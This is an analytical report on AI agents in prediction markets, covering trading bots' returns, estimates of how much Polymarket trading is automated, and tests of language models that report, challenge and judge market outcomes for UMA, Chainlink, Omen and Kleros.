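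Errors matter even more when the agent decides how much to bet. The bot on skills.sh uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes an account grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are right. For a token with price p and estimated probability q, the agent bets a fraction (q − p)/(1 − p) of the account. In the Paris market this is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. A win adds 16.7% to the account, and a loss removes 25%.

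Suppose the market's odds are right and the agent makes ten such bets, winning six and losing four. The expected profit on each bet is zero before fees, but the account shrinks by 20% because the results compound, and a 25% loss takes a 33% gain to recover. Zhang and colleagues limited their agents to 15% of the account in any one market. Under that limit, the same ten bets would shrink the account by about 7.5%.

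### What Olas reports about its agents

Olas reported in January 2026 that its wider prediction economy had processed more than 13 million transactions, but 10 million of these were between agents, such as purchases of forecasts. Olas (2026) counted nearly 14,700 Polystrat trades in 1,750 Polymarket markets by 3 April. Bitquery counted 1.65 billion trades on Polymarket in a year. If Polystrat's agents kept up the same pace for a full year, they would make about 0.006% of that number.

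The figures on returns also come from the developer and are hard to interpret. The CoinDesk article reports a 376% return on Polystrat's best trade. Any winning token bought for $0.21 gives that return, so the figure doesn't show how the agents did on the other 4,200 trades they had made by then. Olas (2025) reports accuracy of up to about 74% for "selected" Omenstrat agents. Without the prices they paid, we can't tell whether they made a profit, because an agent that buys at $0.80 has to be right 80% of the time to break even.

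Minarsch also said that more than 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, compared with less than half that share of human traders. But on figures from two other sources, which cover different periods, Polystrat agents did no better than other traders. Bitquery found that 37.8% of wallets it did not classify as automated made money after fees, in markets that opened and closed within nine days in August 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in May and June and found that about 44% made money.

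### Experiments with real money

*Prediction Arena*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives more detail, with results for each of its six models. The models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, much less than on Kalshi, but that average includes one model that made no Polymarket trades and so lost nothing. The other five lost 1.4% on average. The smaller losses may also partly reflect fewer bets, since the six models made 481 trades on Polymarket in four weeks, or about 17 a day between them, compared with about 51 a day on Kalshi.

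The results also show that winning more bets does not always bring more profit. A version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions on Polymarket but made a loss of 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its positions and made a loss of 0.09%. Profit also depends on token prices, so an agent can break even while losing most of its bets if it buys cheap tokens, or lose money while winning most of them if it buys expensive ones. The Grok model made only 18 trades, so chance could also explain much of its result. On Kalshi, models tended to finish with more money if their first purchase in a market was more often correct, but not if they did more research.

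A much larger experiment involved tokens with no connection to real-world events. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports on 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. In each account, an agent running Qwen3-235B traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. Agents in a successor system, most of them trading with simulated money, lost money and did worse than the retail traders used as a benchmark.

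### How much trading is automated

Two studies of Polymarket's public ledger give very different shares for automated trading. Bitquery counted a wallet as automated if, in some month, it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Joshua Della Vedova, a professor at the University of San Diego's business school, counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or made 1,000 in total. Bloomberg's *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, applied his definition to every wallet active since the start of 2025. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* gives the resulting shares of wallets and volume.

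| | Bitquery | Silverman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of automation | Orders around the clock, typically under a minute apart | At least 50 trades per active day, or 1,000 in total |
| Period | September 2025 to August 2026 | January 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Share of wallets | 0.5% | About 5% |
| Share of money traded | 28% | 75% |

Bitquery's test misses any bot that pauses at night, while Della Vedova's also counts busy humans, since 1,000 trades over more than a year is only two or three a day. Bots' true share of the money probably lies between the two figures. Even by Bitquery's stricter test, bots make 63% of trades.

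Automation is also growing, and it is most common in markets that are close to ending. Bitquery found that the automated wallets' share of the money rose from about 16% in September 2025 to about 29% in July 2026. They accounted for 55% of the money in markets with less than 15 minutes left, but only 16% in markets with more than a week left.

Some of the total volume is wash trading, in which people buy and sell the same contracts to create the appearance of activity. A study by Columbia University researchers, reported by Fortune (2025), attributed an average of 25% of Polymarket's trading over three years to it. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* looked only for wallets that traded with themselves and found a median share of 1% per market. This is a lower bound because a wash trader can use two wallets.

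Neither definition of a bot identifies AI agents well. The busiest model in *Prediction Arena* made 155 trades in four weeks on Polymarket and considered new ones only every 15 to 45 minutes, so both definitions would almost certainly have classed it as human. Simple scripts probably control many of the wallets that do count as bots. Wallets that typically waited less than five seconds between orders made 58% of all trades in Bitquery's data, and an agent that searched the news before each order could hardly trade that fast.

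There is little evidence for the most widely repeated figure for AI agents, that more than 30% of Polymarket wallets use them. The CoinDesk article attributes it to the analytics platform LayerHub but doesn't explain how LayerHub identified those wallets. Noda (2026), in *The Great Prediction War*, instead claims that AI agents make over 30% of all trades. If 30% of wallets did use agents, most of those agents would have to trade too slowly or too rarely for either ledger study to detect them.

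### Where the profits come from

Silverman and colleagues found that the accounts they classified as bots together made $131 million, while everyone else lost the same amount. Most of the profit went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each, and most bots lost money. The definition of a bot could explain part of this pattern, because traders who lose early tend to stop before they reach the 1,000 trades needed to be classified as bots, while winners keep trading.

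Automated traders profited because they bought at better prices, not because they forecast better. Della Vedova's paper, which Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises, covers 222 million trades. Automated traders picked the winning side 49.9% of the time and made $133 million, while retail traders were right 51.3% of the time and lost money. A trader who buys at $0.85 loses five cents per token on average even if they win 80% of the time, while one who buys at $0.45 makes five cents by winning half the time.

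Bots entered markets more than eight days before the outcome on average, compared with about three for casual traders, who often bought after the price had moved. This timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. Most of the rest came from posting offers and letting others pay the gap between buying and selling prices. If these findings hold for AI agents, a model that forecasts better than people will still need to trade before the price moves.

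Bitquery's more recent figures are less favourable to bots. In the nine-day sample from August 2026, automated wallets lost $473,000 before fees and $2.8 million after them, and only 34.4% made a profit. These figures don't refute Della Vedova, because the sample is short and leaves out every market that ran longer than nine days, which excludes most of the early buying that he found profitable. They show that a bot can't rely on making money in short markets, where automated wallets compete mostly with one another and fees take a large part of what they win.

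Traders can also profit from arbitrage, which requires no forecast. One YES token and one NO token together always pay $1. If YES costs $0.55 and NO costs $0.42, a trader can buy both for $0.97 and make three cents whatever happens. Similar gaps appear between related markets. If YES on "Party X wins the election" costs $0.47 and NO on "Party X's candidate Smith wins" costs $0.50, buying both again yields three cents or more, because at least one of the two tokens must pay.

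*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) searched Polymarket's on-chain trades for both kinds of arbitrage. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to 'bot-like' bettors* reports that it found about $40 million in profit over a year, and that the biggest accounts appeared to be bots. A script can easily find the first kind by adding two prices. A language model could help find the second, because it can read thousands of questions and notice which are logically connected.

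The second kind also depends on the oracle. The two election markets may have different deadlines or sources, and people may report and dispute them separately. If the first resolves to NO because the official result came a day too late, while the second accepts media reports and resolves to YES, both of the trader's tokens pay nothing. The trader then loses $0.97 instead of making the three-cent profit that seemed certain.

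## Agents that report outcomes

To report on the Paris market, a proposer has to read the rules, find the station's measurement and make sure the day has ended in Paris. This takes a person a long time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert hired to work out the answers to 100 forecasting questions. The expert could use AI but had to check its work carefully, and needed 13 minutes per question on average. At that speed, a person paid $2 a report would earn about $9 an hour. Kota puts the cost of an answer from UMA's experimental AI reporter at about half a cent.

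### UMA's first attempts

UMA has tested language models as proposers roughly every six months since 2023. For one attempt, around mid-2024, an outside contributor built an agent that ran on a local computer and collected information from websites. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that the agent was about 60% accurate. For comparison, answering NO to all of Kota's 1,189 Kalshi questions would have been right 59% of the time, although those were different markets. The agent's biggest problem was that it often failed to find current information that people could verify. The model also reasoned poorly about the pages it did find, and the program was slow and hard to modify.

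UMA started its next attempt, the Optimistic Truth Bot, in March 2025. At first the bot asked Perplexity a single question and accepted the answer. It sometimes made up facts, and it did badly on simple questions such as bitcoin's closing price or a baseball score. UMA added a component that checked the answers, which reduced the number of made-up facts, and then another that fetched prices and scores directly from their sources.

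### How the Optimistic Truth Bot works

*Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) describes the bot's finished design. The bot answers Yes, No, Too Early, or 50-50, which splits the payout equally between the two sides.

A component called the **router** first classifies the question as price, sports or general. It sends price and sports questions to a solver called **Code-Runner**, which writes a short program to get the answer from a data service. For a bitcoin market, the program might download prices from the exchange Binance, convert the times to the market's time zone and return the closing price. Each program runs in isolation and has 60 seconds to finish.

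General questions go to the **Perplexity solver**, which searches the web. If it is unclear which solver fits, the router uses both. The Paris question would probably go to Perplexity because Code-Runner's templates covered only cryptocurrency prices and sports.

The Perplexity solver has to give a direct answer with citations. To remove unsupported claims, a filter deletes every sentence that has no link, but this doesn't establish that a linked article exists or supports the sentence. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that a newer product, the AI-written news timelines on Polymarket's own website, referred to news stories that did not exist.

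The **overseer** then checks the answer's format, dates and sources, and compares it with the market price. If it finds a problem, it sends the question back to the router with a hint. For example, if Perplexity answered the Paris question with Monday's forecast instead of Tuesday's measurement, the overseer could reject the answer, and the router would ask again with instructions to find the station's reading. After four failed attempts, the bot answers Too Early, waits five minutes and starts over.

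The bot started work only after a human had proposed an answer, because a human report suggests that the evidence is available. UMA therefore did not test whether the bot could tell on its own when a market was ready, although premature reports cause many of the disputes on Polymarket. UMA also acknowledged that people at a stadium can report a final score before any data service has it.

Polymarket Guide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* explains that proposers who follow the written rules exactly can still lose disputes, because UMA's voters also follow unwritten precedents, such as that proposers should wait until data is final. If the Paris station publishes a provisional reading at midnight and a corrected one at noon, an agent that knows only the written rules might report twelve hours too soon.

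### What the 78% and 95% figures mean

By June 2025 the bot had processed more than 3,000 markets. UMA (2025) gives these results in *UMA's AI Experiment*:

| Markets counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All markets | About 78% |
| Excluding Too Early and 50-50 results | 95% |
| Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| "Mention markets", excluding Too Early results | 72% |

In mention markets, traders bet on whether or how often someone will say a particular word. To settle a market about a rally, the bot has to find the right video, get a transcript and count how many times the word appears, and the transcripts are often poor.

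The gap between 78% and 95% probably reflects how often the bot chose to wait. The bot looked at markets only after a human had reported an outcome, and people disputed fewer than 2% of those reports, so nearly all of these markets must have been ready to settle. If the bot had been right about 95% of them, its overall accuracy would have been about 93%. The 78% figure makes sense if the bot wrongly answered Too Early in roughly 18% of markets and the 95% figure excludes those answers. UMA also attributes the gap to the bot's caution.

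These mistakes would cost a real proposer little, because a bot that waits too long loses the reward to someone faster but keeps its deposit. The 95% figure is therefore the better guide to how often the bot's actual reports would be right, provided it could judge the timing equally well without a human reporting first.

*UMA's AI Experiment* compares the bot with people by noting that 98.2% of human reports passed without a dispute. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* repeats this figure as the accuracy of human answers, but undisputed reports can still be wrong. PolymarketGuide's whitelist figures allow a better comparison. The bot did better than the casual proposers (85.8%) and worse than the experienced ones (99.7%).

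In mid-2025 the bot only published these answers on X, without staking any money on them. UMA said the bot might later submit reports to the oracle, but there is no public sign that it has. UMA's November 2025 update on proposers doesn't mention the bot, and the automation that OpenZeppelin describes in the newer contracts opens requests but doesn't answer them.

At 95% accuracy, the bot would be a borderline candidate for the whitelist. An address with only five reports needs to have got them all right, since one mistake would reduce its accuracy to 80%. An agent that is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of getting all five right.

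### Chainlink's test on finished markets

In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Chainlink tested a simpler system on 1,660 outcomes from settled Polymarket markets, each with more than $100,000 in trading volume. The system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, first rewrote each question to make its dates explicit. It then searched the web and downloaded the full text of the pages it found. Finally, the model wrote out its reasoning and chose an outcome, which Chainlink compared with the official result.

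The system was right 89.3% of the time overall. It did much better on sports (99.7%) than on cryptocurrency (85.0%) or politics (84.3%).

Many of the errors involved time. The model had trouble telling whether a page was written before or after the event it was checking. It also had trouble with questions that required counting events over a period, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, or working out which of two announcements came first. Rewriting the questions with explicit dates helped. Chainlink also blames the information available online, since journalists rarely count words or tweets.

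Reporting on a live market is harder than this test. Kota points out that high-volume markets attract a lot of news coverage, so their outcomes are easier to find. He also notes that Chainlink did not exclude events the model might have remembered from its training. All the events were also over, so the model never had to work out whether it was too early to answer.

### What newer tests show

Kota's own test, published in May 2026, reduced the problem of models remembering outcomes by using only markets that closed after the end of April 2025. He tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model, which he calls GPT-5 Nano when describing the method and GPT-4o in the results. The pattern was similar to Chainlink's, but the scores were lower: 92.9% on sports, 79.4% on politics, 66.1% on cryptocurrency and 58.0% on questions about companies.

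Some of the errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but all three models answered NO because none of the ten sources they received mentioned him. Another question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99. The models received only old forecasts and treated the lack of later reports as a sign that it hadn't.

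Every model got the same fixed set of sources, so a better model might have noticed that the evidence was incomplete but couldn't have done much about it. An agent that can keep searching avoids this limit. Bosse and colleagues tested such agents in January 2026 on 1,499 questions about politics, business, court cases and other news. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question, and a fourth running Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed.

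The agents made four errors on the 100 questions that the expert also answered. Twice they confused yes and no, and twice they gave an answer when the question should have been cancelled because the required data was unavailable. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. This habit could be expensive on Polymarket, where the rules usually name a source.

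The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. This is about the same as the Optimistic Truth Bot's error rate on yes-or-no answers, but on a much harder mix of subjects than sports scores and prices. However, the agents had some advantages over a real proposer. The automated system that wrote the questions kept only those it rated as clear and easy to resolve. The agents also answered at least two weeks after the last deadline, when most of the evidence would have been online, whereas Polymarket proposers compete to report within hours or minutes.

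Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, and agents built on the newer models probably make fewer errors. The larger the deposit, the fewer errors a proposer can afford.

### How accurate a paid reporter must be

Let a be the share of an agent's reports that are right, r the reward for a report and B the deposit. Let d be the share of its wrong reports that someone challenges successfully. A correct report earns r, and so does a wrong report that nobody challenges. A wrong report that someone challenges loses B. The expected profit per report is

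r − (1 − a) · d · (B + r)

If the reward is $2, the deposit is $750 and someone challenges every error, the agent breaks even at an accuracy of 99.73%, or one error in 376 reports. With a $5 reward, it breaks even at 99.34%. The table applies the formula to the test results.

| Source of the accuracy figure | Accuracy | Profit per report, $2 reward | Profit per report, $5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
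| UMA's bot, yes-or-no results | 95% | −$35.60 | −$32.75 |
| Kota, confident answers only | 97.87% | −$14.02 | −$11.08 |
| UMA's bot, sports and asset prices | 99.3% | −$3.26 | −$0.29 |
| Chainlink, sports | 99.7% | −$0.26 | +$2.74 |

Kota's figure of 97.87% in the table covers only the 47% of questions on which all three models agreed and had above-average confidence. An agent can be much more accurate if it reports only in such cases and leaves the rest to people. But 97.87% is still too low, because an agent that made about eight errors in 376 reports would lose eight deposits and earn less than one deposit in total.

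Sports are the most promising market for agents, partly because the deposit can be smaller. With the example deposit of $350 in *UMIP-188*, an agent that is right 99.3% of the time would lose an average of 46 cents per report, and one that is right 99.7% of the time would make 94 cents.

By this calculation, the experienced human proposers, who were also right 99.7% of the time, would have lost 26 cents per report at the usual deposit. They probably did better, because the formula leaves out the $250 a proposer gains when someone wrongly challenges a report. In May 2025, when disputers lost in 0.8% of reports, these gains averaged $2 per report, as much as the reward. Now that only about 0.2% of requests reach a vote, the average is at most 50 cents. Some proposers also hold winning tokens and benefit from a faster payout.

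UMA could make reporting more attractive by paying more. OpenZeppelin found that the newer contracts let UMA's software raise the reward for a particular request before anyone answers. A higher reward for ambiguous markets would compensate proposers for their greater risk of losing a deposit.

An inaccurate agent can also make money if people rarely challenge its errors. At a $2 reward, an agent with 95% accuracy makes a profit if people challenge fewer than about 5% of its errors. At a $5 reward, the threshold is about 13%. Challenge rates this low are unlikely in a popular market, because anyone who spots an obvious error can gain $250 by disputing it. They are more plausible in a market that few people watch, and the agent's operator would then have little financial reason to fix its errors.

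An agent would have to give about 1,100 correct answers in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy exceeds the required 99.73%. Bosse and colleagues' study checked 100 answers, which would have been too few to show this even if all of them had been right.

### Agents that post bonds on Omen

On Omen, the small market where Olas' Omenstrat agents trade, other agents already report outcomes with money at stake. Gnosis' *The Rise of AI Agents in Prediction Markets* describes agents called closers, which resolve markets that other agents create and trade in. According to *The Prediction Agent Economy*, closers pay research agents for the final answer and then send the transactions that close the market.

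Valory's *Market Resolver* (2026) documents the software for one such service. The service finds unanswered questions from a chosen list of market creators, gets an answer from one of the mechs that sell forecasts to Olas' traders, and submits it to Reality.eth, where each new answer must at least double the previous bond. The agents pay from a Safe contract wallet that they control. The service is closer to a fixed program that consults a language model than to an agent that plans freely, but it reports and pays without human approval.

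The agent risks a default bond of 0.01 xDAI, or about one cent, since xDAI is a stablecoin worth about a dollar. If every error cost it that bond, an agent with 95% accuracy would lose an average of 0.05 cents per report, about a tenth of what an answer from UMA's bot costs to produce. Bonds this small give the operator almost no financial reason to improve the agent's accuracy, though the operator may still care about the reputation of its markets.

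The service also challenges answers from addresses it doesn't trust, but by default it won't post a bond of more than four cents. Suppose it reports NO in a Paris market on Omen with a bond of one cent. Someone answers YES with two cents, and the service restores NO with four. If the other side then posts eight cents, the service gives up, because its next bond would have to be sixteen. Someone who answered YES before the service did could stop it with a bond of only three cents, because challenging that answer would take six. In either case, YES would become final unless somebody else outbid it or paid for arbitration.

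During such an exchange, the service reuses the mech's original answer instead of querying it again. This saves money and time, but if that answer was wrong, the service will keep defending it even after someone has published better evidence.

The operator could also hold tokens whose value depends on its own agent's answer. This is possible because the service withdraws funds supplied for trading and redeems outcome tokens once a market has settled, while a companion program creates markets and manages those funds. Polymarket's human proposers can have the same conflict of interest, but overruling one of them requires a $750 deposit and possibly a vote, whereas overruling this service costs a few cents.

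Olas publishes its traders' accuracy and the number of transactions each type of agent makes, but nobody appears to have measured how often the closers are right. This makes the traders' results harder to interpret, because Omenstrat's reported accuracy of up to 74% presumably depends on the outcomes recorded on Omen. If a trader and a closer both rely on mechs that make the same mistake, the trader's wrong prediction will count as correct.

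## Agents that challenge and judge disputed outcomes

A wrong report does little harm if somebody challenges it in time and the voters correct it. An agent could help by checking every new report and disputing the wrong ones, or by reading the evidence in a dispute and deciding which side is right. An agent that challenges reports needs to be very accurate, because nearly all reports are correct and each mistaken challenge costs far more than a successful one earns.

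### When a challenge pays

A disputer loses an amount B if the challenge fails and gains G if it succeeds. If q is the probability of success, the expected profit is qG − (1 − q)B, which is positive when q is greater than B/(B + G).

The bond in a dispute is typically $750, according to *Resolution*, a page of Polymarket's documentation. This includes UMA's $250 fee, and the winner receives half of only the other $500, so the threshold is the 75% calculated earlier. Vulners (2022) reproduces code from an earlier UMA oracle that also added the fee to the bond to get the total deposit. *Resolution* describes the winner's reward as half of the loser's bond, which would make G half of B and the threshold two-thirds if it applied to the whole $750.

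The threshold depends on the size of the bond, which OpenZeppelin notes can vary between requests in UMA's newer contracts. With a $250 fee, it works out as follows:

| Bond | Disputer risks | Disputer can gain | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $350 | $50 | 87.5% |
| $500 | $750 | $250 | 75% |
| $5,000 | $5,250 | $2,500 | 67.7% |

Two-thirds is therefore the limit for very large bonds, where the fee hardly matters. Small bonds make reporting cheaper but give challengers a poor bet.

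*Market Resolution*, by 0xkowloon, explains that UMA keeps half of the bond to deter dishonest proposers from disputing their own reports when they see a challenge coming. If the disputer received the whole bond, a proposer who did this would get all the money back and lose nothing by lying. Because UMA keeps half, self-disputing costs the proposer $500 at the usual bond size, but honest challengers also earn less.

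### Why accurate reporters leave challengers little to earn

If a share e of reports is wrong and a successful dispute gains G, someone who checks every report and disputes only the wrong ones earns an average of eG per report, minus the cost of checking. Polymarket's experienced proposers were right 99.7% of the time, so a $250 gain per successful dispute averages $0.75 per report. At 13 minutes per report, the time Bosse and colleagues' expert needed, the checker earns about $3.50 an hour, even if nobody else disputes the errors first.

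The proposer whitelist reduced what challengers could earn. Before the whitelist, the less accurate proposers raised the overall error rate to about 0.86%, and at that rate challenging would have earned almost $10 an hour.

If people stop checking because reports are reliable, lying becomes safer. Someone whose tokens would pay $10,000 if a false answer were accepted might lose $750 if their report were successfully challenged, so lying is profitable on average unless the chance of a successful challenge exceeds 93%. Once enough people lie, checking becomes profitable again. In the simplest version of this situation, which game theorists call an inspection game, the share of false reports settles near the cost of a check divided by G, the point where checking breaks even. That share is 1.7% if checks are done by a person who wants $20 an hour, at $4.33 per check, and 0.002%, or one report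 in 50,000, if they are done by a model at half a cent per question.

Cheap models could therefore make even very reliable reports worth checking, but this calculation assumes that the checks are always right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, as UMA's bot was on yes-or-no answers, and checks 1,000 reports, of which three are false. It will probably catch all three but also flag about 50 correct reports. Disputing every flagged report would win about $700 and lose about $37,000. To break even, the model could wrongly flag at most about one correct report in a thousand.

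A more promising method is to have a person review the reports the model flags. Reviewing 53 reports instead of 1,000 would take about eleven and a half hours and earn roughly $60 an hour. Competition would reduce these earnings, and the person would have to finish each review before the challenge window closed. The method also works less well if proposers use similar models, because the checker would tend to miss the same errors their models make.

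Real disputers don't seem to make a living from these rewards. *UMIP-188*'s figures for May 2025 show that disputers won only about 56% of the time. At the usual deposit, they would have lost an average of about $190 per dispute. Many probably had money in the market or misjudged their chances. The win rate also contradicts the warning in Polymarket Guide's *Why You Probably Shouldn't Propose* that a proposer whose report is disputed will almost certainly lose.

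Some challenges succeed without correcting a false outcome. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes "dispute hunting", in which people challenge a report because the official source hasn't been updated yet, even though the result is already known. An agent would be good at this, since it only has to compare the rules with a web page. If many agents did it, proposers would become more careful about timing, but traders would wait longer for their money.

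Another approach makes checking compulsory. Kleros Forum's *KIP-85*, a draft proposal for the Kleros court, would have a few randomly drawn reviewers agree or disagree with each jury's ruling. If most disagreed, the case would go to appeal. Reviewers could lose their stake but never gain anything, so their income would not depend on finding errors. However, they would have little reason to volunteer, and little reason to read a case carefully if juries were nearly always right.

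### How often models agree with UMA

Judging a dispute means deciding which answer fits the market's rules. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested whether language models would reach the same results as UMA. In October 2025, they collected data on 140,582 Polymarket markets and selected the 259 that had been disputed and had since settled. They asked five models to search the web and decide each market under its rules. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

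| Model | Agreement with the official result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three models differ by only four markets, too few to say which is best. The last row shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate.

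These scores may be too high. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information available before UMA's decision, but the software didn't enforce this, so a model searching months later could easily have found an article reporting the dispute's result. Kota handled this better by removing sources published more than a day after a market's resolution date.

The 259 markets also include some that never reached a vote, because a market's first dispute is ignored and a second report is accepted if nobody challenges it. These markets were probably easier to judge than those where both reports were disputed. Wen and colleagues don't separate the two groups, so the 89.58% doesn't measure agreement with UMA's voters. They also don't say how many markets ended in NO, which would show how accurate a program would be if it always answered NO.

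Even perfect agreement with UMA would not prove a model accurate, because UMA's result may be wrong. In a market with more than $200 million in trading, UMA decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, and many traders rejected the ruling. A model that sided with them would be marked wrong in this test. Voters may also have their own interests. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal finding that some voters held positions in markets they judged. If 5% of the official results were wrong, a model with 89.58% agreement could have a true accuracy between about 85% and 95%.

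A voting agent's earnings, however, depend on whether its votes agree with the final result. UMA's penalties are so small that an agent that was wrong a tenth of the time would keep about nine-tenths of its earnings from staking, while the same error rate would ruin a proposer.

### Predicting which markets people will dispute

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict which markets would be disputed. They gave four models the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which people had later disputed. Each model saw twelve worked examples first. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

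Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 57.01%, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 at 54.10%, Qwen Max at 47.31% and GPT-4o at 39.98%. Claude's small advantage would be of little use on the real platform, where disputes are rare. Claude flagged about 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the others. If people dispute 2% of all markets, only about 3.4% of those Claude flagged would end in a dispute.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events outside the rules, such as conflicting news reports or late official results. This is plausible, since nobody can tell from the text of the Paris market that the rain gauge will break. But GPT-4o's score is too far below 50% to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have given 60.02%, better than Claude. The rules therefore seem to contain useful information that the model misread. Perhaps long, detailed rules prevent disputes, and the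 model took them as a sign of trouble.

### Combining three models

Several models together might make fewer errors than one. Kota tested this with the three models and 1,189 Kalshi questions described earlier. The best single model, DeepSeek V3, was right 82.42% of the time. A simple majority vote scored 82.93%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence scored 83.43%.

The improvement over DeepSeek is 12 questions. Kota calls it statistically significant, but the paper's tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with a debate between the models, not with DeepSeek.

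Voting helped so little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three models with 82% accuracy would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

All three models wrongly answered NO when asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. They worked out that the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but answered NO because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. All three were also wrong about whether the word "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album. One took "Star" to be the name of a performer, and the other two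 answered that the word wasn't in the lyrics.

Voting also gave inconsistent results on related questions. In 67 of the 486 markets that supplied more than one question, voting got at least one right and at least one wrong. On a real platform, traders who noticed this could bet on the inconsistency.

### Why the debate scored lower

Kota also had the models debate. Each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer before a final majority vote. Accuracy was 76.11%, lower than that of any of the models working alone.

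Kota attributes the result to persuasion, in which a model that is confidently wrong can lead another to abandon the right answer. In earlier research, debate had raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. Models can check each step of an arithmetic argument, but they can't check arguments about ambiguous evidence in the same way, and a wrong argument may sound as good as a right one. The OpenAI model's results fit this explanation, since it changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones.

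However, persuasion can explain only part of the drop, because the models rarely changed their answers. Of 3,567 answers, 88 changed, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Even if every harmful change had flipped a majority vote and no helpful one had, the debate would have lost 3.8 percentage points, but the actual gap between the debate and the ordinary majority vote was 6.8 points.

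Most of the drop in accuracy came before the debate began. Undoing the changes the models made during debate gives a first-round accuracy of about 75% to 76%, compared with 81% to 82% when they worked alone. When all three agreed from the start, they were right 80.24% of the time, compared with 88.34% in the version without debate. Kota describes the first round as identical to that version, but the published prompts differ. The difference in wording may have caused much of the drop, so a fair test of debate would have to use the same prompt in both versions.

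The debate did not help with the hard questions either. When the models disagreed at first, their final majority was right about 54% of the time.

### Agreement and confidence as a filter

Kota's most useful finding is that one can often tell which answers to trust. The table shows the accuracy of the simple majority vote, with the number of questions in brackets. "High confidence" means the models' average stated confidence was in the upper half, about 0.91 or more.

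| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agreed | 97.87% (563) | 75.42% (415) |
| The models disagreed | 56.52% (46) | 58.18% (165) |

Higher confidence went with much greater accuracy, but only when the models agreed. Kota therefore proposes automatically settling the 47% of questions on which the models agreed with high confidence (top left) and sending the rest to people.

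The 97.87% accuracy may be optimistic, because Kota chose the cutoff using the same questions he tested it on. Even at that accuracy, 12 of the 563 answers were wrong, an error rate of about 2%. That is roughly twenty times the maximum from the earlier calculation, so a challenger who used this filter would do badly.

Some of the remaining errors could have occurred because the models had to answer YES or NO even when the sources did not contain the answer. Kota suggests letting them say that the evidence is insufficient, which would send more of these cases to a person.

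### Agents in blockchain governance votes

Researchers have also compared agents with token holders in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), blockchain projects whose token holders vote on matters such as spending and software changes. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, built an agent on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini and had it choose an option for 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The agent could read each proposal, the forum discussion and the voting so far, and it received market price data.

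The agent chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with an average of 76.6% for human voters who had taken part at least five times. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, calls this the most systematic evaluation to date and concludes that language models can already approximate the median voter.

This conclusion depends heavily on easy votes. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, so an agent could score well by recognising the obvious choice. In the 156 votes where the winning option had 60% or less, the agent agreed with the result only 54.2% of the time. In those votes it sided with a larger share of individual voters than of tokens, which suggests it was worse at predicting what the largest holders wanted.

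Seeing the vote count does not explain the high overall score. When Capponi and colleagues hid both the discussion and the count, agreement fell only to 91.7%. They don't give a separate figure for close votes, where knowing which side was ahead would have helped most.

Governance votes differ from oracle disputes because a proposal to spend money has no factually correct answer, but they still show why an average can mislead. UMA's votes are also usually lopsided, so an agent could match most of UMA's results and still be unreliable in the few disputes that divide voters. Wen and colleagues don't break down their results by how close the vote was.

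### AI jurors at Kleros

Kleros, the court that draws small juries from its token holders, has gone further than most in testing AI jurors. Kleros (2026) reports that in 2025 it launched an Automated Curation Court, with rules and fees adapted for AI agents, and ran test cases in it. It also had language models review past and current cases to compare the models with human jurors, but the update gives no results.

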